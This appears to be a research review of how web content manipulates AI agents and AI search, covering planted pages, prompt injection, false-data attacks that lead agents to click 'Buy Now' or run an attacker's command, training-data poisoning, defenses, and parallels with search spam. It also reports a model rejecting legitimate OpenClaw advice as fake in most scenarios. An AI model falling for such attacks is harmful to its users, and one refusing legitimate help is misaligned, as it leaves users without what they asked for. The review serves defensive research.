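All these tests measure chatbots' answers, much of which comes from pages the chatbots have just looked up. The original warning about LLM grooming was about training, for which there is less evidence. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It attributes the increase partly to the site's robots.txt file and its sitemap, which lists the site's pages so that crawlers can collect them easily.

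A page in the archive may never be used to train a model. To look for memorized text, the researchers gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the openings of articles and let it continue. It reproduced an article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorizing them.

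The test couldn't settle the question for Pravda because the model's training data end in December 2023, before most of the network's pages existed. DFRLab still expects the archived pages to skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. That is plausible for narrow topics and languages with little other text. But only 40,000 of the archive's billions of pages come from the network, and no one has yet traced a model's answer to them.

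A developer can block a site from an assistant's search results at any time, but removing its influence from a trained model may require expensive retraining, so it is safer to filter the site out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes a filter that covers the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions. Filtering by domain has limits because the network's operators keep adding new domains, and the stories they copy remain available from the original sources.

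## How easily does web content change what agents say and do?

In controlled experiments, leading AI models rarely obey instructions planted in web content, but many accept false evidence or data from it. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 carried out 0.2% of injected instructions in one test and acted on false data in 49.1% of attacks. Most of these experiments give the steering content directly to the agent, so they don't measure how often agents come across it.

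### Six kinds of trap

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sorts steering content into six types by the part of an agent's work that it affects.

| Trap | What it affects | Typical effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content injection | Perception | The agent reads commands that people don't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording shifts its conclusions |
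| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False material in its memory influences later tasks |
| Behavioral control | Action | The agent leaks data or acts for the attacker |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Many agents react to one signal at the same moment |
| Human-in-the-loop | The supervising person | A misleading summary wins approval for something harmful |

Franklin has said researchers have demonstrated attacks of every type, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. But the paper itself calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop types more theoretical, and the experiments below mostly concern the other four.

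People often repeat the paper's figure that hidden instructions take over agents in up to 86% of cases. It comes from WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues that tests web agents against simple, human-written injections. The 86% is the highest rate at which agents were partly diverted from their task. Attackers achieved their full goal much less often, as Franklin and colleagues point out, but *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's range of 16% to 86% simply as attack success rates.

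### Planted pages that agree with one another

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted pages get a search agent to recommend a particular brand. They wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each one chose a brand for an imaginary attacker to promote. The agent's search tool returned stored Google results, with planted pages replacing the top result or the top three. Thirteen models answered every request under six kinds of attack and once without any.

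| Planted content | Average success | Highest for any model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden instruction to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Promotional search snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

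Attack success depended most on the model. None of the 264 attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while 31.4% worked on Gemini 3 Flash. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden commands succeeded in 2.3% of cases, while false evidence hidden in the same places succeeded in 18.2%.

In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, several planted pages worked better than one because they seemed to come from different sources. The success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same page or changing its position in the results made almost no difference. Tang and colleagues, who studied the Chinese GEO network, propose that assistants count a coordinated group of pages as one source, and these results support that proposal.

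An attack can also influence an answer without getting the brand recommended. When the three pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the brand still moved clearly toward what the attacker wanted. With hidden text, under 3% did, and some of those shifts are probably chance variation between answers.

GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was one of the models tested, which could have biased the results. But Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of the answers and agreed with GPT-5.4-mini's judgments every time.

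The two most resistant models seem to have withstood the attacks for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged that the planted pages looked coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini, against which 0.8% of attacks succeeded, searched very little and probably relied on what it had learned in training.

That would explain why GPT-5.4-mini did so badly when Chen and colleagues asked about something newer, add-on skills for the AI agent OpenClaw. When three planted pages recommended an invented skill, the model gave the command to install it in all ten scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But even without an attack, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate partly because it rejects good advice along with bad.

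### Flawed products on a shortlist

An unknown brand has to get onto the agent's list before the agent can recommend it. Many sellers have an easier task because their product is already on the list, though it doesn't meet the buyer's needs. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, including baby monitors and office chairs.

For each request, the researchers took the products and web pages that ChatGPT's shopping research had found and picked three products that were not the best match. They then rewrote one page about one of these products and left everything else unchanged. The 22 versions of the rewrite ranged from leaving out a limitation to presenting a seller's page as an independent buyer's guide. As a control, they also rewrote the page truthfully in the same format.

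| Model | Flawed product in top three, truthful page | Flawed product in top three, average of eight realistic attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% |

The largest increase was 83.2 percentage points, for Devstral Small 2 with a page that combined every technique. Agents also often ranked the flawed product first. Gemma's top recommendation broke one of the buyer's firm requirements in 75.6% of cases, up from 16.9% with the truthful page.

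Even when Gemma's answer recognized the product's shortcoming, the product reached the top three in 58.6% of cases, compared with 92.8% when the answer missed the shortcoming.

These rates are far higher than those in the search experiment, even for the same model. Attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 20.1% of the time there and 72.6% here. Much of the gap probably comes from the task, since it is easier to get a real product into the top three of a shortlist than to get an unfamiliar brand recommended. Three of the four models are also fairly small, and no Claude, GPT or Gemini model was tested. The figure of 83.2 points therefore shows how badly a recommendation can go wrong, but it doesn't predict how the best-known assistants would do.

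### One comment and many questions

A deep-research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that these agents keep returning to the same pages, many of which anyone can add to. This could make the agents easier to mislead than the number of pages they read suggests. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the systems retrieved were on platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. One system retrieved the same video for 11 different questions comparing products.

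The researchers then simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words to one of these pages to promote an invented business or product. Their program inserted the words into the search results before they reached the agent, leaving the real page unchanged. Co-STORM, the most easily influenced system, received the altered text in 60.6% of runs and named the invented entity in 30.7% of its reports, or about half of the runs in which it received the text. OmniThink was the most resistant. It passes on only the passages closest in meaning to each part of the report, which left out some of the planted text.

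The subject also mattered. When the system writing a report had received the planted text, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in the report at least two thirds of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared no more than 30% of the time.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. The researchers didn't attack commercial products, because that would have meant posting false content on the real web. Instead, they counted citations. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written pages, while OpenAI's product took 0.4%. OpenAI's therefore looks less exposed, although it may read pages it doesn't cite.

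After an early version of the study became public, a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized that it was a target of this kind of promotion and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. Changing the text of one page led the system to recommend a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

### Clicks and commands

An agent that can click or run programs may do harm before anyone reads its answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks that get an agent to do the wrong thing while it continues with the user's task. An agent relies on information from its software, such as who wrote a comment or which button is which, and the model receives this information alongside text from strangers. In these attacks, a stranger's text imitates the trusted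 information, and the model treats it as genuine.

Suppose a user asks a web agent to summarize a product's reviews. One review contains false information about the page, which leads the agent to press "Buy Now" when it is trying to load more reviews. Researchers successfully carried out attacks like this on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. They also got three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to run an attacker's command that seemed to come from a software project's maintainer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the problems.

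The researchers compared false data with injected instructions on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks. The GPT-5.2 agent followed 0.2% of 935 injected instructions but acted on false data in 49.1% of 108 attacks. Part of this gap may exist because the false-data attacks are newer. AgentDojo's instructions date from 2024, so developers have had time to train against similar ones. An attacker who adapts to the model would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

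GPT-5.2 was also among the models most likely to accept false data on web pages. In a simpler test, six models read lists of page elements that included a false entry. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini accepted it every time, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro accepted it a third of the time.

### Papers that lead nowhere

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, tested whether agents that resist false claims also avoid wasting time. In one task, agents read ten passages, some false, and then judged whether a claim was true. In the other, they followed references through a collection of real scientific papers to which the researchers had added invented papers that cited one another.

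Five models released in late 2025 or early 2026 did both tasks. When half the passages were false, 42.5% of the models' verdicts were wrong. In the other task, the models opened an invented paper in 72.7% of runs, and about 36% of their visits to papers were to invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest wrong verdicts, at 26.3%, but opened an invented paper in 58% of runs. Qwen3.5 was near the average for wrong verdicts, at 46.5%, and opened an invented paper in 99% of runs.

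An agent can lose time this way without accepting any false claims, so fact-checking what it reads wouldn't protect it. But the damage was more limited than the paper's references to infinite loops suggest. In the larger set of runs, on models from 2024, agents that entered a trap returned to its first paper about once in every two runs. Most made a detour and moved on. The experiment also gave the attacker control over what the agent's tools returned, which an ordinary web publisher doesn't have.

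The older runs also suggest that false text works best in a neutral tone like a news agency's, which led to wrong verdicts in 54.8% of cases, compared with 42.4% for formal writing full of citations and 36.9% for text that read like a rumor. An assistant that distrusts only exaggerated language would therefore miss the most effective kind.

### Defenses against commands

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of defenses, reports that training models to put the user's instructions above text from tools reduces the risk of injection but doesn't remove it. Such training probably explains why GPT-5.2 followed so few injected instructions even without other defenses, but it did little against false data. Choi and colleagues then added other defenses to the same agent.

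| Added defense | Success of false-data attacks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan made before the agent reads outside content | 40.7% |
| Random codes attached to data labels | 28.7% |
| Separate model for reading untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Limits on what the agent may do | 22.2% |
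| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

The filter caught 34.9% of the injected instructions but none of the false data, which contains no commands to detect. Checking the agent's actions against the user's request also misses false data, because the agent is still doing what the user asked.

Using two models separates instructions from data more thoroughly. One model reads the untrusted text and can pass on only values, such as a price or a sender's name, while the other decides what to do without seeing the text. This keeps an attacker's commands from reaching the second model, although the first can still pass on a false price.

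Random codes make trusted labels hard to imitate. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, marks page elements with such codes and resisted the false-button attack. The codes didn't help when the agent processed a whole list, for example to add up payments, because it included the false entry without checking its code.

Only strict tracking stopped every attack. It labels each piece of data with its origin and blocks actions that depend on untrusted data. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Limiting the agent's actions reduced task completion only to 81.4%, but more than a fifth of the attacks still worked.

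### Asking the user first

Many agents ask for confirmation before a risky step, which helps only if the user can tell what is wrong. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't tell the user which element it would click or why. Naming the "Buy Now" button would have given the user a reasonable chance to stop the purchase.

The coding agents showed the command and their reasons for running it. But those reasons were based on the same false data, such as a recommendation that the maintainer never made, so the request looked sound. A user could detect the attack by checking who wrote the comment in the original discussion. Few people would do that every time, since they use the agent to avoid such work.

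### Checking the evidence

Defenses against commands in web pages help little against persuasive pages. In *SafeGEO*, telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages changed the flawed product's success rate by three points or less. Having the model list the supporting and conflicting evidence for each product before ranking them worked better, cutting the rate from 78.3% to 39.1% for Qwen and from 90.9% to 73.2% for Devstral. Both were still far above the rates with a truthful page. Asking the model only to give reasons and citations for its choices made the problem worse for two of the three models tested.

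General warnings have modest and uneven effects. When Chen and colleagues told search agents to scrutinize and compare sources, the attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, intervene earlier, when the search system decides which pages the model will read. They trained a small ranking model to lower the rank of pages rewritten for AI visibility, and gave the answering model written guidance on which sources to use. Each test question came with ten pages, one of them rewritten. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, and the models used the other pages slightly more. A simple safety warning reduced the share only to 47%, and a filter for unusual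 text had almost no effect.

This is a large improvement, but "attack success" here means only that an answer cited a rewritten page, which was still accurate because the rewriting kept the original's facts. Some of those answers would presumably have cited the original page anyway. The system learns to recognize the rewriting rather than to judge whether a source is reliable, so it could also push down an honest site whose owner has added statistics and clearer headings.

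Assistants could also ignore pages that anyone can edit. Zhang and colleagues found that this blocks their attack on deep-research agents but makes the agents' reports worse, since forums are sometimes the best source on questions such as how to cancel a subscription.

### Could a defense ever be complete?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data can't solve prompt injection. They use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. A laboratory may send a patient's results to the doctor, for instance, but not to the patient's employer.

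Suppose an agent booking a hotel finds a request for the guest's passport number on a web page. Some hotels need the number, so the agent can't refuse every such request. It has to work out who is asking and why, and it learns much of that from pages an attacker may have written. The attacker can misrepresent where the number will go, make an improper request seem normal, or combine it with a proper one. If the agent sends the number whenever the context looks right, the attacker can imitate that context, but stricter rules will make the agent refuse requests from some real hotels.

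The argument assumes that an attacker can imitate everything the agent uses to recognize a proper request. It is weaker where the agent can check facts against a source the attacker can't write to, such as the user's own booking records. It also covers only whether a successful attack exists. If such attacks are hard enough to find, an agent could still become safe enough for many tasks.

The results for strict data tracking fit the other half of the argument, that stricter rules block legitimate work. Strict tracking stopped every false-data attack, but it also blocked more than half of the ordinary tasks. Similarly, a developer can guarantee that an agent won't reveal a passport number by not giving it access to one, but then the user has to fill in the hotel's form.

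## Is this search engine spam again?

Content written to steer AI agents is partly search engine spam again. People write it for the same reasons they once wrote search spam, and AI search already resists most of the old tricks. But an agent can spend money or send data because of a page, and its user may never see the other pages it could have relied on. Explicit instructions to AI systems are still rare on the web, though pages written to get into AI answers are already common in search results.

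### Stuffed keywords and farmed links

Search spam grew because a high rank was worth money. *Topical TrustRank* notes that most searchers look only at the first screen of results, typically ten. The organizers of the first international workshop on the problem, AIRWeb (2005), wrote that hundreds of millions of daily searches gave site owners a strong incentive to do whatever it took to rank highly.

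Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* defines spamming as any deliberate action meant to make a page look more relevant or important than it deserves. Some techniques boost a page's rank, and others hide the boosting from people.

Keyword stuffing is the simplest way to boost a page's ranking. Search engines scored a page partly by how often it used the words in the query, giving more weight to rare words. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, its frequency is 0.2. If 4 of the 40 pages in a collection contain the word, its rarity is 40/4 = 10, and the page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2. A spammer can't make the word rarer, but repeating it until it makes up 15 of the 30 words raises the score to 5. Spammers often hid the extra words from visitors by making them the same color as the background.

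Links were harder to fake. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) introduced a score meant to reflect the human attention a page receives. A page's score r(p) depends on the pages that link to it:

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

Each linking page q divides its score among its ω(q) links. N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. The last term gives every page a small score regardless of who made it, which spammers exploit by building link farms. If a spammer builds 1,000 pages that all link to one target, and the target links back to each of them, the target's score is about 460/N. That is roughly 3,000 times the 0.15/N of a page with no incoming links. Doubling the number of pages in the farm nearly doubles the target's score.

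According to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, such farms had been too expensive for most spammers but became very common once domains and hosting got cheap. Spammers also posted links in blog comments and bought expired domains to inherit the links that still pointed to them. Others used cloaking, which means recognizing a search engine's crawler by its network address or user agent string and serving it a different page from the one visitors see.

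### Penalties and borrowed trust

Search engines employed staff to find spam pages by hand, then stopped crawling those pages and removed them from the index. This worked but was slow and expensive, so Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, looked for a way to use each human judgment to assess more pages.

Their method relies on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. They checked 1,250 promising sites by hand, out of 31 million indexed by the search engine AltaVista, and kept 178, each run by an identifiable body such as a university or a company. They then calculated PageRank but gave only these 178 trusted sites a score of their own. Every other site could get a score only through a chain of links that started at a trusted site. A link farm scores zero if no such chain reaches it, however many pages it has.

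When the researchers divided the sites into 20 tiers by PageRank, almost 20% of the sites they checked in the second-highest tier were spam. The top five TrustRank tiers contained virtually none. TrustRank moved spam sites from that second PageRank tier down seven tiers on average, which lowered their ranking but didn't remove them. One of the researchers labeled all the sites they checked. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links, and the method couldn't distinguish honest new sites from spam among them.

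Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggested that a crawler could defeat cloaking by identifying itself as an ordinary browser. Publishers now accuse AI companies of disguising their crawlers the same way.

### When steering pays

People write both spam and steering content as long as the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost. If a spam page costs $10 and each visitor brings in 5 cents of advertising revenue, the page needs more than 200 visitors to make a profit. Filters reduce the chance of success, and removal from the index raises the cost because the spammer has to start again on a new domain.

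*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models competition among sellers as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. All sellers would be better off if nobody manipulated the rankings, but each can gain by doing it. Whether they can keep cooperating by not attacking depends partly on the cost of an attack. Language models have made text very cheap to produce, so even sellers who would rather compete honestly may feel they have to manipulate the rankings too.

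Writers of steering content also reuse templates, as spammers did when they copied whole web directories. A few dozen templates account for nearly all the explicit instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. In the Chinese GEO network, Tang and colleagues identified 478 title templates, each used for at least ten articles. The most used, a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appears 751 times on 215 accounts.

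The contest between writers and filters also continues. Spammers once stuffed so many keywords into pages' keyword tags that search engines began to ignore the tags. In the first days of September 2026, the bicycle campaign in Tang and colleagues' data abruptly stopped relying on rankings, and 71 of its 80 articles that month took other forms. Many warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then presented the client's "real" standing. The change coincided with a Chinese regulator's bulletin about GEO, though the data can't show that the bulletin caused it.

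The line between honest optimization and spam is also unsettled. Matching a page to what people search for is good practice in ordinary search. But *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a site claiming to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may persuade a model simply because the claim matches the question. A filter would have to check whether the claim is true before classifying the page as spam.

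### Old spam against AI search

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a Web Conference paper, tests whether spam that gets into Google's results also gets into AI search results. Black-hat SEO is search engine optimization that breaks the engines' rules. The researchers searched Google for 11,800 terms, some related to illegal goods and others just popular, and took 1,000 spam pages from the top 50 results. They ran the query matching each page three times on each of nine AI search systems, 27,000 requests in all, and checked whether the page was among the answer's sources.

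| Stage | What counts as a block | Blocked, of attacks that reached the stage | Blocked so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding the query | The system doesn't search | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Retrieving pages | The spam page isn't among the results | 98.2% | 98.48% |
| Writing the answer | The answer doesn't cite the spam page | 85.2% | 99.78% |

Keyword stuffing never worked. Mixing promotion into copied legitimate text worked best. The AI search engine Komo was the most vulnerable system.

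The total of 99.78% overstates how well AI models judge sources. Chen and colleagues chose pages that had succeeded for one exact query on one search engine, and many of those pages would probably have failed on any other engine. Most AI systems also reword the question before searching. When they ran the reworded queries on Google itself, 98.16% no longer returned the spam page. Much of the protection therefore came from the change of wording, which spammers could learn to anticipate, rather than from a model's judgment of the source.

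ChatGPT blocked every attack, but it ran no search for 75.8% of the queries. It usually treated those queries as statements, and otherwise refused on safety grounds. The study used older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5. Qian and colleagues say the 99.78% measures whether the spam page survived to the end, not whether the answer caused harm.

Tactics designed for AI search did better. Chen and colleagues built 450 test websites, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product, and asked AI search systems for recommendations from those sites only. On Perplexity, plain pages made up 7% of the test pages retrieved. Pages that anticipated reworded queries made up 20%, and pages broken into short passages made up 28%. Mixing promotion into copied news, the strongest of the old techniques, did worse than a plain page on six of seven systems and no better on the seventh.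 The pages competed only with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do against the rest of the web. The ChatGPT and Gemini models refused to open the pages.

What the spam promotes has also changed. Earlier studies found that at most a fifth of Chinese search spam promoted ordinary goods and services, while most was for gambling, counterfeits and unlicensed pharmacies. In the network Tang and colleagues studied, 96% of the articles for lesser-known clients promote ordinary goods and services. Before citing sources, the AI systems in Chen and colleagues' study dropped about three quarters of the illegal sites they had retrieved, but there is no safety reason to drop an article about an ordinary product such as cat food.

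### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that an agent may act on a spam page by placing an order or revealing a password, while a search engine that ranks the page highly usually just wastes the searcher's click. Spam aimed at agents can therefore be profitable at a lower success rate. If a $10 page could get an agent to pay out $5,000, it would break even by succeeding once in 500 attempts. A filter strong enough to make advertising spam unprofitable could still leave attacks on agents profitable.

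Users also see less when a single answer replaces a list of results. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) argue in *GEO-Flag* that a list lets people compare competing sources, while a single answer makes it harder to notice where a claim came from. This difference is real but easy to overstate, because searchers rarely looked past the first screen of results. A model can also compare more pages than most people would, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected coordinated pages in an earlier experiment.

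The same GEO article can now influence assistants from several companies, each with its own filter. The very uneven results in Chen and colleagues' test suggest that a page one company blocks may still get through at another. Spammers used to write mainly for the ranking method of one dominant search engine, and a page lost most of its value when that engine removed it.

Trust based on links doesn't help much when the spam is on a reputable platform. Gyöngyi and colleagues had to leave 22 hosts of personal pages out of their evaluation because the pages on each were too varied to label the whole site good or bad. Bilibili and Reddit pose the same problem on a far larger scale, and a GEO article posted there doesn't need a link farm.

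Finally, some site owners write steering content to back up a refusal that crawlers have ignored. Removal from the index punished search spammers because they wanted a higher rank, but an owner who tells AI systems to stay away would welcome it, having already requested as much through the consent signal. A filter that deletes the instruction but keeps the page would override the owner's refusal a second time.

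### Eight in a million, or one in eleven?

How adversarial the web looks depends on whether one measures the prevalence of steering content or an agent's exposure to it. Prevalence is the share of all web pages that contain such content, while exposure is how much of it an agent encounters in the pages it reads.

Khodayari and colleagues' rate of eight pages per million measures prevalence. Agents read search results rather than random pages, so how often they meet explicit instructions may differ from what this rate implies. An agent that read 50 random pages for each task would meet an explicit instruction in about one task in 2,500, since 50 × 8/1,000,000 = 0.0004.

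Search could raise or lower agents' exposure to explicit instructions. The most popular sites contain the fewest such instructions, and Chen and colleagues found that most AI search systems favor popular sites, which should lower exposure. But an attacker who targets one query can greatly raise exposure for that query. Neither Khodayari and colleagues nor Google measured how often search results contain instructions, so the figure of one task in 2,500 is only a starting estimate.

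Chu and colleagues estimated how often ordinary searches return pages optimized for AI answers. They trained a classifier to recognize pages rewritten for that purpose, then ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real users' queries. It flagged 8.9% of them. At that rate, an agent that read 50 such search results would come across four or five optimized pages on average.

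That estimate depends on how well the classifier separates optimization from ordinary AI writing. It flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages, which suggests few false alarms on text by people. But in tests, its false alarm rate was about 11 percentage points higher for AI-written text than for human writing. Only a fifth of the pages had a usable date. Among those, the flagged share was 7.0% for pages last modified in 2024 and 16.4% for pages last modified in 2026, and some of that rise may reflect more AI writing. A flagged page may also be accurate.

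| Study | What it counts | Out of | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Pages with explicit instructions to AI systems | Pages in a general web archive | 0.0008% |
| Chu and colleagues | Pages that look optimized for AI answers | Pages returned for ordinary searches | 8.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Pages linked to one paid network | Pages cited in answers to nine questions the network targets | 4.5% to 20% |

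Tang and colleagues' share is thousands of times Khodayari and colleagues' rate, but the two don't conflict because they measure different things. Khodayari and colleagues looked for commands in a broad sample of the web. Tang and colleagues measured paid persuasion in what assistants cite when a buyer asks just the question a seller has prepared for. Multiplying either figure by the number of pages an agent reads would give a wrong estimate for the other kind of content.

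The old spam surveys also mixed the two measures. Spam made up 6.9% and 8.1% of the pages sampled in 2002 and 2003, but 18% of the sites in another sample. That sample gave equal weight to each tier of PageRank, so it overrepresented prominent sites and came closer to measuring what searchers would see.

Even when a model retrieves a page, the page may not influence its output. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment in which one type of attack got its page retrieved in 91% of trials. The page survived a second ranking in 62.5%, and the attack succeeded in the model's final output in 48%.

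### Alarm and calm

One reason for alarm is the number of pages agents read. A service that handled ten million 50-page tasks a day would encounter about 4,000 explicit instructions to agents each day, even if its agents chose pages at random. Persuasive pages are far more common, and in experiments they changed models' answers more often than commands did. Sellers have only begun to write for agents that can make purchases, and the defenses that worked best against link farms don't detect paid articles on respectable platforms.

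The argument for calm is that the web has been adversarial for decades and is still useful. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes web search as perhaps the largest adversarial setting in which algorithms operate. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10% to 15% of web content was spam, yet people kept using search engines. The engines mainly had to keep spam off the first screen. Most of the instructions to AI agents now online are crude or defensive, and leading models rarely obey them. Gemini's sources were only slightly more optimized than Google's ordinary results, by 1.4 percentage points when each query counted equally.

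There seems to be less reason to worry about questions with many good sources. The risk is greater for purchases and obscure subjects, where writers can prepare for the exact question and a single bad page may be enough to mislead an agent. A search engine that keeps 99% of spam off the first screen is doing well, but an agent that makes ten purchases a week and gets 1% of them wrong will choose the wrong seller about five times a year.

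## What follows for training agents?

Reliable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones, which could tilt training data toward worse sources. So far, models trained without pages from sites that refuse crawlers have lost little general knowledge. A small number of planted pages can have a large effect, and 250 documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden flaw. Developers can train agents to ignore commands in web pages, but the same training may also make agents ignore publishers' requests.

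### What refusals remove

Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that refusals were most common on the sites that supply the most training text. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. About a quarter of the misinformation sites have no such file. Among all working sites, the shares were 57.8% and 6.7%, up from 23% and 4.6% in September 2023.

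Reputable and misinformation sites may differ less in what crawlers can collect from them. When the researchers requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked the requests. Under another Anthropic name, Anthropic-AI, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%. The requests didn't come from Anthropic, so some of these sites may have been blocking impostors.

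*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 10.6% of the million most visited websites and 25.2% of the top thousand block GPTBot completely. Among 3,668 news outlets, the blocking rate depends heavily on the outlet's rating.

| Outlet's rating | Refuse GPTBot |
| --- | --- |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
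| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

The two studies agree partly because both use Media Bias/Fact Check. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sorted 15,200 websites by who had shared them on Twitter. Of the sites with a politically mixed audience, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with about 7% of sites shared mostly by Democrats or mostly by Republicans. In September 2022, before OpenAI announced GPTBot, mixed and partisan sites refused Common Crawl's crawler at about the same rate.

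Training data has shifted in the same direction. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the dataset built from Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from sites with a strongly partisan audience rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused this. The comparison starts three years before most refusals, and much else about the web changed in that time. Their discussion section also gives much larger increases for partisan sites than their results show. By one measure the data improved, since the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

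Refusals also have little effect on pages that Common Crawl has already collected. In FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, more than 20% of the text from crawls before 2024 came from sites that now refuse Common Crawl's crawler.

### Images that every user downloads again

Rules that name specific crawlers can also miss the downloading of image datasets. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs drawn from Common Crawl. CommonPool contains the images' web addresses but not the images, so everyone who trains on it has to download the images themselves. The usual download tool doesn't call itself GPTBot or CCBot, so rules for those names don't apply to it.

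Of the English-language samples from the 50 domains that supply the most images, about a quarter came from hosts that block GPTBot from their whole site. Many site owners probably added that rule after Common Crawl visited. Terms of service were stricter than robots.txt, and 60% of the samples came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping.

Other refusals are attached to the image itself. The researchers estimate that 122 million English samples carry a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata, and that 9% to 13% of all images have a watermark. These marks don't necessarily mean that the owner refuses AI training, and software can't read them reliably. When the best watermark detector they tried on web images flagged an image, it was right only about half the time. The dataset also leaves out the address of the page where each image appeared, so developers often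 can't check that page's terms.

Storing addresses instead of images also creates a security problem, because whoever owns a domain can change the images stored there. In their study of anti-AI tools, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could have bought expired domains for about $60 and replaced 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images.

### Does the loss reach the model?

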